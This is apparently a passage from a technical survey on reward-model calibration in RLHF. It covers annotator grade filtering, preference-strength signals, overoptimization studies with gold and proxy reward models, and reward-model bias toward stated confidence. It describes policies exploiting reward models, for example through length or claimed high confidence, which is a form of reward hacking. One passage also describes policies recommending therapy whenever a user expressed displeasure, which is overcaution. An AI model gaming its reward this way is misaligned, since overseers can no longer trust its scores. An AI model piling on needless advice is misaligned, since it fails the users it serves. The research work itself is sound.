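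Wang and colleagues raised this figure to 0.878 by filtering. For each pair of responses, they kept the three most similar grades and dropped the pair if those grades spanned more than two points. They then averaged the three grades, rounded the result, and dropped pairs that rounded to 0. Grades on opposite sides of zero can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and the average of any three grades that include both rounds to 0. The retained annotators therefore prefer the same response in every remaining pair.

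This filtering removes most of the information about preference share. If five annotators give grades of 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, the filter keeps the three 1s, and the data records a slight but unanimous preference for the second response. In fact, only 60% of the annotators preferred the second response, and the average of all five grades was −0.6, which favors the first. High agreement after filtering is therefore weak evidence that annotators use the scale alike, and a reward model trained on the filtered data can learn little about which pairs people disagree on. HelpSteer3-Preference uses nearly the same procedure.

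The helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer2 data offer some support for the grades. The grade for a pair correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale. But annotators rated helpfulness just before they compared the responses, so they may have tried to make the two consistent.

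The pattern of grades also differs between groups of annotators and prompts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around "better" in each direction, while grades for multilingual prompts cluster around "equal". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies that supplied the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between responses. Differences in training between the companies can't fully explain the pattern, because the company that handled the general, scientific and coding prompts also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades peak at "equal". The scaled loss gives more weight to groups that use strong grades more readily.

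Grades can also change with the policy. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using newer versions of its chat model to write the responses. As the model improved, the share of pairs graded "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and the share graded "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between two good responses. If they are right, the responses had become closer in quality. But raters might also have become stricter or more lenient about what counts as significant as they got used to good responses. Having later annotators regrade some of the early pairs would separate these explanations and show whether a margin chosen for an old policy still suits a new one.

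### Indirect signals of strength

Stated grades take extra effort to collect, and raters may not judge the strength of their own preferences well, so researchers have looked for substitutes such as response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals only to rank comparisons by preference strength. It first groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, so that a slow reader's times aren't compared with a fast reader's. It then ranks each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score gap of 0 at the end. The reward model learns score gaps that reproduce this order, with the Plackett-Luce model giving the probability of each ranking. For a group with one comparison, this gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

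On simulated data with artificial response times, the method matched the standard loss using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Results were mixed on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons with four annotations each. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 models for each signal and tested them on RewardBench 2.

- Response times performed poorly, possibly because annotators also had to enter grades and justifications, which lengthened the recorded times.
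- Stated strength, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 percentage points over the standard loss, which was not statistically significant.
- Agreement among the four annotators added 3.0 points, and about 30% fewer comparisons were enough to match the standard loss.

The most useful signal was therefore agreement among four people, which roughly measures how many people prefer a response rather than how strongly they prefer it. Agreement may have helped because four people's choices are less noisy than one person's reported preference strength, or because it identified comparisons with doubtful labels. Either explanation could hold even if the reward model had not learned accurate score gaps.

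Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring how well a reward model has learned preference strength by correlating the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps between responses. This correlation doesn't depend on which response scores higher or on the overall scale of the scores, so it can't replace a calibration test. It also requires the true gaps, which researchers have in simulations but not for real preferences.

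Another approach records which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses these second-level comparisons to infer a separate margin for each pair. The variant with the best ranking accuracy was not the one whose score gaps correlated best with the true margins. This can happen because accuracy counts near-ties and obvious cases equally, so a model can gain accuracy by correcting many weak preferences while misjudging the size of the strong ones. Choosing a reward model by accuracy may therefore lose some information about preference strength.

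*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated preference strength without asking raters for more information. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same comparisons and used the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses as the strength of the preference. When the average was negative, the models mostly scored the rejected response higher. Training on the pairs with the lowest averages made a reward model worse. The method is useful for finding suspect labels, but it can't validate score gaps because it estimates strength from those gaps. Ten models trained on the same data can all miss the same factual error and score two responses far apart when people are divided between them.

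### Items with 25 ratings

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. Each item received 25 independent judgments, either ratings of a single response or choices between a pair. Scores from reward models and from language models used as judges followed average human ratings less closely both when responses were of similar quality and when raters disagreed about them.

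Some of the decline for similar responses occurs because their true average ratings vary less. Suppose a reward model's scores, converted to rating points, equal the true average rating plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, scores and measured averages correlate at 0.88. If a researcher selects responses whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.35, even though the reward model's errors are the same size.

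Disagreement also makes the averages noisier, but with 25 raters the effect is small. In the same example, raising the standard deviation of individual ratings from 1 to 1.8 lowers the first correlation only from 0.88 to 0.84. So if contested responses vary as much in quality as the others, a large drop in correlation on them would be better evidence that reward models handle divided opinion badly. An average rating is also a poor target for contested responses, because ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 have the same average as unanimous 3s.

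Researchers can't tell from a correlation, or from Llama 2's plot, whether score gaps match preference shares. They could tell from repeated choices between the same two responses if they grouped pairs by score gap and checked both the average share and how much the shares vary within each group. With 25 choices per pair, an observed share of 73% has a standard error of about 9 points. That is too imprecise to test the prediction for a single pair, but precise enough to distinguish a pair that divides people evenly from one on which nearly everyone agrees.

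## Experiments that change the responses being scored

Collecting new human choices between each policy's responses is expensive, so most controlled experiments either alter responses that people have already judged or use another model in place of human raters.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They tested one public reward model on Reddit posts (the prompts) and summaries (the responses) from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

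| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, translating the summaries cut accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about 1 point. Translating the posts cut accuracy by 2 points and confidence by almost 6, so ECE fell. Shrinking the score gaps of any overconfident model would also lower its ECE, so the drop doesn't mean the model judged summaries of translated posts better.

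Nearly three quarters of the error on translated summaries was already present on the English ones, and a temperature fitted on the English pairs would remove that part. If every pair had the average confidence for its row, the model with that temperature would be about 6 points overconfident on translated summaries and 3 points underconfident on translated posts, so no single temperature would correct both.

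To control the size of the shift, the researchers also changed words in the summaries at random, varying the probability of a change. At low probabilities, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became more overconfident. At high probabilities, confidence fell too, and ECE dropped below its value for intact summaries. Translation had about the same effect as changing words with a probability of 15%.

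A few wrong words probably disturb both scores without narrowing the typical gap between them, so the model might predict 86% on average but be right 64% of the time, an error of 22 points. When most words are random, both summaries are nonsense and get similar scores. The model might then predict 53% and be right 51% of the time, an error of only 2 points. This calibration is uninformative, like that of a model that gives every response the same score. The researchers also kept the original human labels throughout, and these may not hold for such text.

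Scrambling the posts had much less effect. Even with completely random posts, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. A random post gives no information about whether a summary is faithful, so the reward model must have scored the summaries largely on their own features. Such a model might give high scores to a policy that writes fluent summaries with invented details, although the experiment didn't test this.

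LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted pairs from the scores alone, using the negative logarithm of the sum of the two exponentiated scores. A pair with low scores counts as unusual. A random pair of translated summaries came out as more unusual than a random English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method is badly suited to a policy in training, because training raises the scores, so the policy's responses would look more typical as training continued. It also depends on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows to vary from prompt to prompt.

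Translated and scrambled text doesn't closely resemble a new policy's responses, which are usually fluent, in the same language, and different in length, tone or the kinds of mistakes they contain. Random word changes are also unrelated to the reward model's errors, whereas training favors responses that the reward model overrates. LeVine and colleagues say that their word changes don't represent any real-world shift. Still, their results show that one reward model's calibration can change substantially when only the responses change, and that the size of a shift doesn't predict the size of the calibration error.

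### A large reward model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They drew pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the one with the higher gold score the winner. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold score is the true preference by definition, they could measure the damage from overoptimization at every stage without paying human raters.

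The proxy score kept rising as they optimized harder, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed two different curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α controls the early gains, and β controls how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh them. Both constants depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope is infinite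 at d = 0.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gold score would not fall back to its starting level until about 200 billion responses per prompt. A developer using best-of-N with such a proxy would therefore waste computation long before the policy became worse than at the start.

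Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This test makes the formula more credible than one fitted after the fact. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grew roughly in proportion to d. A developer who sees only proxy scores therefore can't tell from their curve when the gold score has peaked.

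Larger proxies resisted overoptimization better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, but β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the gold score kept rising for longer with a larger proxy. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times over didn't improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

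The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores grew by almost the same amount. The study has no other evidence on whether different policies exploit a reward model differently. Because these two policies came from the same family and had the same fine-tuning, the result doesn't rule out larger differences between policies that different companies trained on different data.

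KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain in gold score. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given KL divergence. The researchers warn that the effect of the penalty may depend on their training settings.

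### Proxy scores, gold scores and calibration

The synthetic labels contain no disagreement, even for close pairs where the gold model might predict only a 55% chance that one response is preferred. A proxy trained on them therefore learns score gaps that are too wide to match even the gold model's probabilities. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues corrected this with temperature scaling, fitting the scores to the gold model's predicted probabilities on validation pairs instead of to human choices. They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

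The proxies therefore had the best single scale for the validation pairs, but their scores still moved away from the gold scores as the policy changed. For example, a policy might reach an average proxy score of 1.5 and an average gold score of 0.5. If every response had the average score, the proxy would predict that the new policy beats the starting policy 82% of the time, while the gold model would predict 62%. The proxy would then be 20 points overconfident on the new responses, even though its scale suited the earlier ones.

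The published curves don't support such an exact conversion. An average gap doesn't determine an average win rate, as the earlier example of a policy with mixed gains showed. The researchers also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, but they don't say whether they did this before or after computing the probabilities used to fit the proxies. One unit may therefore mean different things on the two curves. Late in training, the average gold score falls while the average proxy score rises. These doubts don't affect that disagreement, because positive rescaling can't change the direction in which either average moves.

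Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. They also prove that if the proxy's random errors and the gold score are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score, though more slowly, so such errors can't explain the fall.

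In one of their examples, a proxy and a gold model rank two responses to the same riddle differently. The riddle is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, and the gold model scored it −0.34. If these scores are log odds, the proxy predicts that people choose the tornado over the sponge 66% of the time, and the gold model predicts 31%.

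The same example shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person. The proxy's highest-scoring answer among 30,000 responses was a convoluted one about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the score for "A sponge". Most people who know the riddle would presumably prefer "A sponge". A proxy could therefore have low error relative to the gold model without being calibrated to human preference share. The difference between proxy and gold scores probably also understates the difference between proxy and human judgments, because the two models share an architecture and similar pretraining and may make some of the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues give this correlation between the models as a reason their results might not transfer to real raters.

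*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the design with newer models, with the language model GPT-4.1 as the gold standard. The reward came from rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and a smaller model checked. On medical and financial prompts, policies trained with basic rubrics improved early and then declined, both in GPT-4.1's comparisons and on separate benchmarks. More detailed rubrics delayed the decline. The rise and fall also occurs with a stronger judge and a different kind of reward, but the study didn't refit the 2022 curves or test them against human choices.

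### Two reward models from one dataset

To test for overoptimization, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) also used a second reward model in place of people. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, a "train model" and a "test model". They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the train model and scored them with the test model.

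The two models agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. The researchers concluded that the policy had begun to exploit the train model, which had become overconfident about the policy's performance. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

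The test tends to understate errors in the scores because it can detect only those that the two models don't share. Both started from the same kind of pretrained model and learned from the same group of crowdworkers, who judged responses from the same policies. If those crowdworkers rarely checked facts, both models may overrate confident falsehoods, and their scores will rise together as the policy learns to write them. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

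The size of the bias depends on how much of the error the two reward models share. Suppose the true gaps between responses and a reference have a variance of 1. Both models add the same shared error, with a variance of 0.5, and each adds its own error with the same variance. All of these are independent and normally distributed. Among responses that the train model scores 2 above the reference, the true gap averages 1, the shared error 0.5 and the train model's own error 0.5. The test model scores these responses 1.5 above the reference on average. The train model therefore overestimates the gap by 1, but the difference between the two models' scores is only 0.5, half of the overestimate.

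Splitting the data also biases the test in the other direction. A reward model trained on half the comparisons has larger errors of its own than one trained on all of them, so the policy may start to exploit those errors sooner. So 150,000 samples is not a reliable stopping point for a policy trained against a reward model trained on the full dataset.

The two models' average scores could agree perfectly throughout training even if both models' score gaps were twice as wide as human choices justified, so that agreement isn't evidence of calibration. Having crowdworkers judge the policy at several points during training is slower, but it detects both errors the models share and a wrong scale.

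Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on human-labeled comparisons of responses from three sources and tested it on held-out pairs from each. It ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came mostly from the initial models, 70% when an earlier reward model had helped select them, and 67% when they came from policies trained with RLHF. The training data included all three kinds of response, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The later responses were better and probably closer to each other in quality, which would lower the accuracy of even a calibrated model.

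### Which policy writes the training responses

Researchers can also change the responses a reward model learns from, rather than the ones it scores after training. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the covariate-shift argument is a reason to train it on responses from the policy it will score. But while that policy is still weak, it rarely writes good responses, which a stronger model can easily supply.

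Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that errors in ranking the best responses harm the optimized policy most. They express true and predicted quality as ranks from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's responses and derive a formula for how often the optimized policy beats the starting one. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the top half of responses, another reverses the bottom half, and both order the rest correctly. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the two resulting policies are equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, but the formula gives a win rate of about 60% for the first and 90% for the second, nearly the win rate with perfect ranking.

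They then compared sources of training data on medical prompts. For each prompt, they drew two responses from either the policy they were going to train, Qwen3-8B-Base, or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. They trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on each set of choices and a third on both, then used each model to train the policy. The table gives the policy's win rate against a stronger version of Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria from experts.

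| Source of the reward model's training responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| The policy itself | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The reward model trained only on Gemini's off-policy responses improved the policy greatly, but on-policy data worked better by 4.4 points. With 1,000 test prompts, that difference is a little over two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. Combining the sources gave the highest win rate but no gain on HealthBench. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on the Gemini responses led the reward model to learn superficial features that GPT-4.1 favors. The combined set was also twice as large, which may partly explain its higher win rate.

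The comparison changes the quality of the responses as well as their source. Two responses from Gemini are both likely to be good, which makes the choice between them harder and GPT-4.1's label less reliable. Responses of about the same quality as the policy's, but from a different model, would separate the two effects. The amount of data also matters. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 pairs from each source, and they note that other groups have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million off-policy samples.

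Their tests of rubrics come closer to keeping the reward fixed and changing only the policy. They compared the basic rubrics' rankings with GPT-4.1's choices on pairs of responses from each of two policies. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from the weaker policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, and two good responses often meet the same criteria. The drop therefore includes both wrong rankings and ties.

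In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) report the same advantage for on-policy data with a different kind of reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. To train it, they drew 16 responses to each mathematical problem from the policy they wanted to improve and had a larger model mark each one correct or incorrect. They report that this judge improved the policy more than judges trained on other models' responses, and more than larger language models without special training as judges.

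During training, the judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so its best strategy is to give the more likely verdict. It should answer "correct" whether the chance of correctness is 60% or 95%. This reward doesn't train the judge to express degrees of preference, and the judge can become more accurate without learning anything about how large that chance is.

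Both studies measure how good the trained policy is or how often the reward picks the right response, and neither reports ECE for preference predictions. On-policy data could have helped by improving the ranking, correcting the size of the score gaps, or both. Zhang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for ten epochs, long enough to overfit individual labels, so these models could be badly overconfident on responses from every source, even though one source produced a better policy. New GPT-4.1 choices between pairs of responses from the trained policies would have been enough to plot a reliability curve for each reward model, though only for calibration to GPT-4.1's preferences.

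### Responses that state their own confidence

Adding a single line to a response can also change how a reward model ranks it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each response in pairs from RewardBench, using a prompt that asked for the rating so that it wasn't out of place. They then compared two copies of the same response, one with a random high rating (7 to 10) and one with a random low rating (0 to 3).

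The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher in 97% of cases when the response was the one RewardBench labels as better, and in 87% of cases when it was the worse one, for which low confidence would have been more appropriate. The bias was weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference comparisons, whose output probabilities can serve as reward scores. Tulu-2-DPO-7B scored the high-confidence copy higher about 59% to 60% of the time for both kinds of response.

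The researchers also added a low numerical confidence rating to the end of the better response and a high one to the end of the worse response. ArmoRM's ranking accuracy fell from 92% on the original pairs to 41%, and Tulu's fell from 75% to 64%. For ArmoRM, the confidence rating often outweighed the differences in content that had determined its ranking of the original pairs.

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack responses with explicit confidence ratings. Comparisons between responses without confidence ratings don't directly determine how much such a rating should add to the score. A reward model could therefore be well calibrated on ordinary responses and become overconfident once a policy learns to claim high confidence in everything it writes.

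The counts record only which copy scored higher, so they don't give the size of any such error. The experiment also had no human raters, so it can't show whether stated confidence sways people just as much. The ECE values that Leng and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper don't settle this, because they compare a policy's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct.

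## Checks during policy training and across finished models

The checks below compare reward scores with outside judgments of what actual policies wrote, either at points during training or after it had finished.

### Predicted and actual preference for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early check of this kind in 2020. They trained several summarization policies against the same reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

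Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, they chose the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually, predicted and actual preferences became anti-correlated. The gold-model curves have a similar shape, but here people made the judgments.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this kind of failure. Suppose one policy's summaries all score 0.8 above the reference and another's all score 2.2 above it. These gaps predict that labelers will prefer the summaries to the reference 69% and 90% of the time, but suppose the actual rates are 60% and 30%. Dividing the gaps by a temperature above 1 brings both predictions closer to 50%, yet the worse policy still gets the higher prediction.

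The reward model's training data included few summaries from policies like these. Of the roughly 47,000 comparisons, only 2,599 included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. That policy had a KL divergence of 1.8 from its starting policy, while one of the policies in the test had a KL divergence of 250. The project's final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

The researchers don't establish which flaws the policies exploited, but they found a bias toward length in a later reward model. They had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy that learned to write longer summaries would gain more in score than in human preference.

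Labelers' standards can also change during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. Labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, so a change in their standards is unlikely to explain the decline.

### Why reward scores overestimated crowdworker Elo

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues compared reward scores with crowdworkers' choices at several points during training. At each turn of a conversation, two versions of the policy each wrote a response, and the crowdworker picked one. The researchers fitted Elo scores to these choices.

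They also predicted each version's Elo from the average reward-model score of its responses to held-out prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the later versions, but by much less than predicted. Here too, the researchers had dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker was unsure. That can't account for the overestimate, because dropping them tends to raise the better version's win rate.

Bai and colleagues suggest three causes. The held-out conversations differed from the live ones, score gaps may not add up across several versions because preferences can be intransitive, and the reward model may have scored the trained policy's responses too high. They compared four measurements to separate these causes.

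| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | Held-out prompts | Average reward score |
| Scores on live data | Crowdworkers' conversations | Average reward score |
| Rankings on live data | Crowdworkers' conversations | Wins, if the higher-scoring response always wins |
| Crowdworker preferences | Crowdworkers' conversations | Wins, as crowdworkers chose |

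The change from held-out prompts to live conversations accounted for a significant part of the excess. In the held-out prompts, other models had written the assistant's earlier turns, and the policy added only a final response. In live conversations, the two versions being compared had written all of the assistant's earlier turns. This part of the error therefore came from applying an estimate from one set of conversations to another, and it doesn't show that the reward model scored the responses it was given incorrectly.

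The second measurement may be distorted by any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt. Such constants canceled out in the original prediction because every version answered the same prompts, but they may not cancel in the live conversations, which differed between versions.

Replacing the scores with rankings made little difference. Both measurements can exceed crowdworker Elo even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated, so this result does not establish that the score gaps were about the right size or that the remaining excess came from wrong rankings. Suppose the gaps between a new version and an old one are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.6.

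- The average gap converts to 174 Elo points.
- The new version scores higher on 73% of pairs, which converts to about 176 points.
- People choose the new version with the predicted probability on each pair, which averages 67% and converts to about 120 points.

The first two figures nearly match, as they did in Anthropic's data, and both are about 55 points too high. The average score is misleading because it counts large gaps in full, even though a win rate can't exceed 100%, and the ranking is misleading because it treats a 55% preference as a certain win. The excess that remained on live conversations is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. A fairer test would be to average the predicted probabilities over the pairs that crowdworkers judged and convert that average to Elo, which gives the correct 120 points in this example.

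Bai and colleagues also compared the policy's scores during training with the range of scores in the reward model's comparison data, a check that requires no new judgments. In an earlier training run, the policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range, but its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail. Policies from that stage often gave exaggerated answers to remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reward model isn't necessarily wrong at the edge of its data, but few comparisons were available there to test it.

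Other results suggest that a reward model can still be useful on unfamiliar policies. Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons that almost all involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models. According to crowdworkers, policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained against these reward models. Training was less stable for the smaller policies, which the researchers attribute to the difference between those policies' responses and the reward models' training data.

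### Lower accuracy on better policies

Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the initial models' responses to 70% on selected responses and 67% on those from the RLHF-trained "online" policies. They interpret this decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. They also say that reward models become less calibrated at high scores, but these accuracies don't test that claim.

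A calibrated reward model's average confidence equals its accuracy. If all pairs from a source had the same score gap, gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71 would match the three accuracies of 74%, 70% and 67%. The reward model would then be calibrated on every source, and its accuracy would fall because the better responses are closer in quality. If its average confidence instead stayed at 74% on every source, it would be overconfident by 4 points on the selected responses and by 7 points on those from the online policies. Bai and colleagues don't report average confidence by source, so either is possible.

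OpenAI's final reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs in which both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback. A calibrated model could have this accuracy if its scores for the two summaries typically differed by about 0.5. ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with the reference, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from those trained with human feedback, no better than chance.

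If a reward model misscores all of a policy's responses by the same amount, the error cancels in every score gap between two of those responses, as it did in the earlier example of pairs matched by length. For example, if a policy always writes in a tone that the reward model overvalues, the reliability curve for that policy's own pairs can still be perfect. Detecting the error requires comparing the policy's responses with those of other policies.

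### Reward scores and Chatbot Arena ratings

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in finished models by comparing reward scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. They took 24 policies with known ratings and used five public reward models to score the policies' responses to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts for automatic evaluation.

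Policies with higher Elo ratings generally had higher average scores from all five reward models. A clear exception was gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 model further trained on preference comparisons. Its average score sometimes exceeded those of policies with much higher Elo ratings.

To measure the disagreement, the researchers first use the Elo formula to convert the ratings of a policy O and a reference policy R into an expected win rate for O. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected win rate of 64%, counting ties as half a win. The reward model's predicted win rate is its Bradley-Terry probability that O's response beats R's, averaged over all prompts. The "mismatch degree" compares the two rates:

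mismatch degree = |predicted − expected| / max(expected, 1 − expected)

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. If the reward model predicts 80% for the policy with the 100-point lead, the mismatch degree is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. A prediction of 48% gives the same value, because the measure ignores whether the prediction is too high or too low.

The SimPO version of Gemma had a rating of 1216 and GPT-4o-mini had 1272, so people should prefer the Gemma model's responses about 42% of the time. The table gives the win rate that each mismatch degree implies if the reward model overvalued the Gemma model. The correction described below involved further training on relabeled comparisons. The last three columns report average accuracy on RM-Bench before the correction, after a control that used the same training with uncorrected labels, and after the correction.

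| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Implied win rate for Gemma | RM-Bench: original | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 79% | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 74% | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 73% | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 71% | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 51% | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Four of the five reward models therefore overestimated the Gemma model's win rate by about 30 points or more. Zhu and colleagues also scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, including those without Arena ratings. Many of the 60 highest-scoring models were small ones trained on preferences. The researchers suspect that these models scored highly because they share training methods or datasets. If so, preference training may have given their responses features that reward models score too highly, as training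 directly against a reward model can.

The problem also appeared in judges that write out a verdict instead of giving a score. On 1,000 prompts, the researchers had several judges compare the Gemma model with DeepSeek-V3, which should win about 71% of the time based on the reported mismatch degrees. Skywork-Critic, a language model trained on preference data to act as a judge, chose DeepSeek-V3 only 34% of the time. Two models trained to reason before answering, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, chose it 76% and 78% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek developed both that judge and DeepSeek-V3.

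Even a mismatch degree of zero wouldn't prove that a reward model is calibrated. The measure compares two averages, so it is like a calibration test with one bin. A reward model that predicts 90% on half the prompts and 38% on the other half matches an expected win rate of 64%, even if people prefer the policy's response 64% of the time on every prompt.

### Whether Arena ratings apply to AlpacaEval prompts

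The expected win rates come from prompts written by Arena users, while the predicted win rates come from AlpacaEval. Zhu and colleagues justify the comparison by citing a 98% rank correlation between AlpacaEval results and Arena ratings. That correlation means the two sources rank models in nearly the same order, but one policy could still beat another more often on one set of prompts than on the other.

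The researchers' own data include large differences between Arena and AlpacaEval results. Llama 3.1 405B has an Arena rating 19 points above that of an earlier GPT-4 model, which implies a 53% win rate against it, but its AlpacaEval win rate is 39%. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and adjusts for length, so the prompts may not explain all of the difference. The correlation is also least useful for the SimPO version of Gemma, which has the highest AlpacaEval win rate of the 24 policies (72.4%) but ranks ninth by Arena rating.

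Still, the prompts could explain Skywork's prediction only if their effect were very large. A 79% win rate over GPT-4o-mini corresponds to a lead of about 230 Elo points, but the Gemma model trails it by 56. The difference of about 286 points is nearly as large as the 295 points between the highest and lowest Arena ratings among the 24 policies.

The five reward models also give different predictions for the same responses. One predicts that 79% of people would prefer the Gemma model on AlpacaEval prompts and another predicts 51%, so at least one of them must be off by 14 points or more. The evidence that some reward models mispredict how often people would prefer this policy's responses is therefore strong, but the exact size of the error depends on the assumption about Arena ratings. Human choices on about 400 AlpacaEval prompts would measure the true share with a standard error of 2.5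 points.

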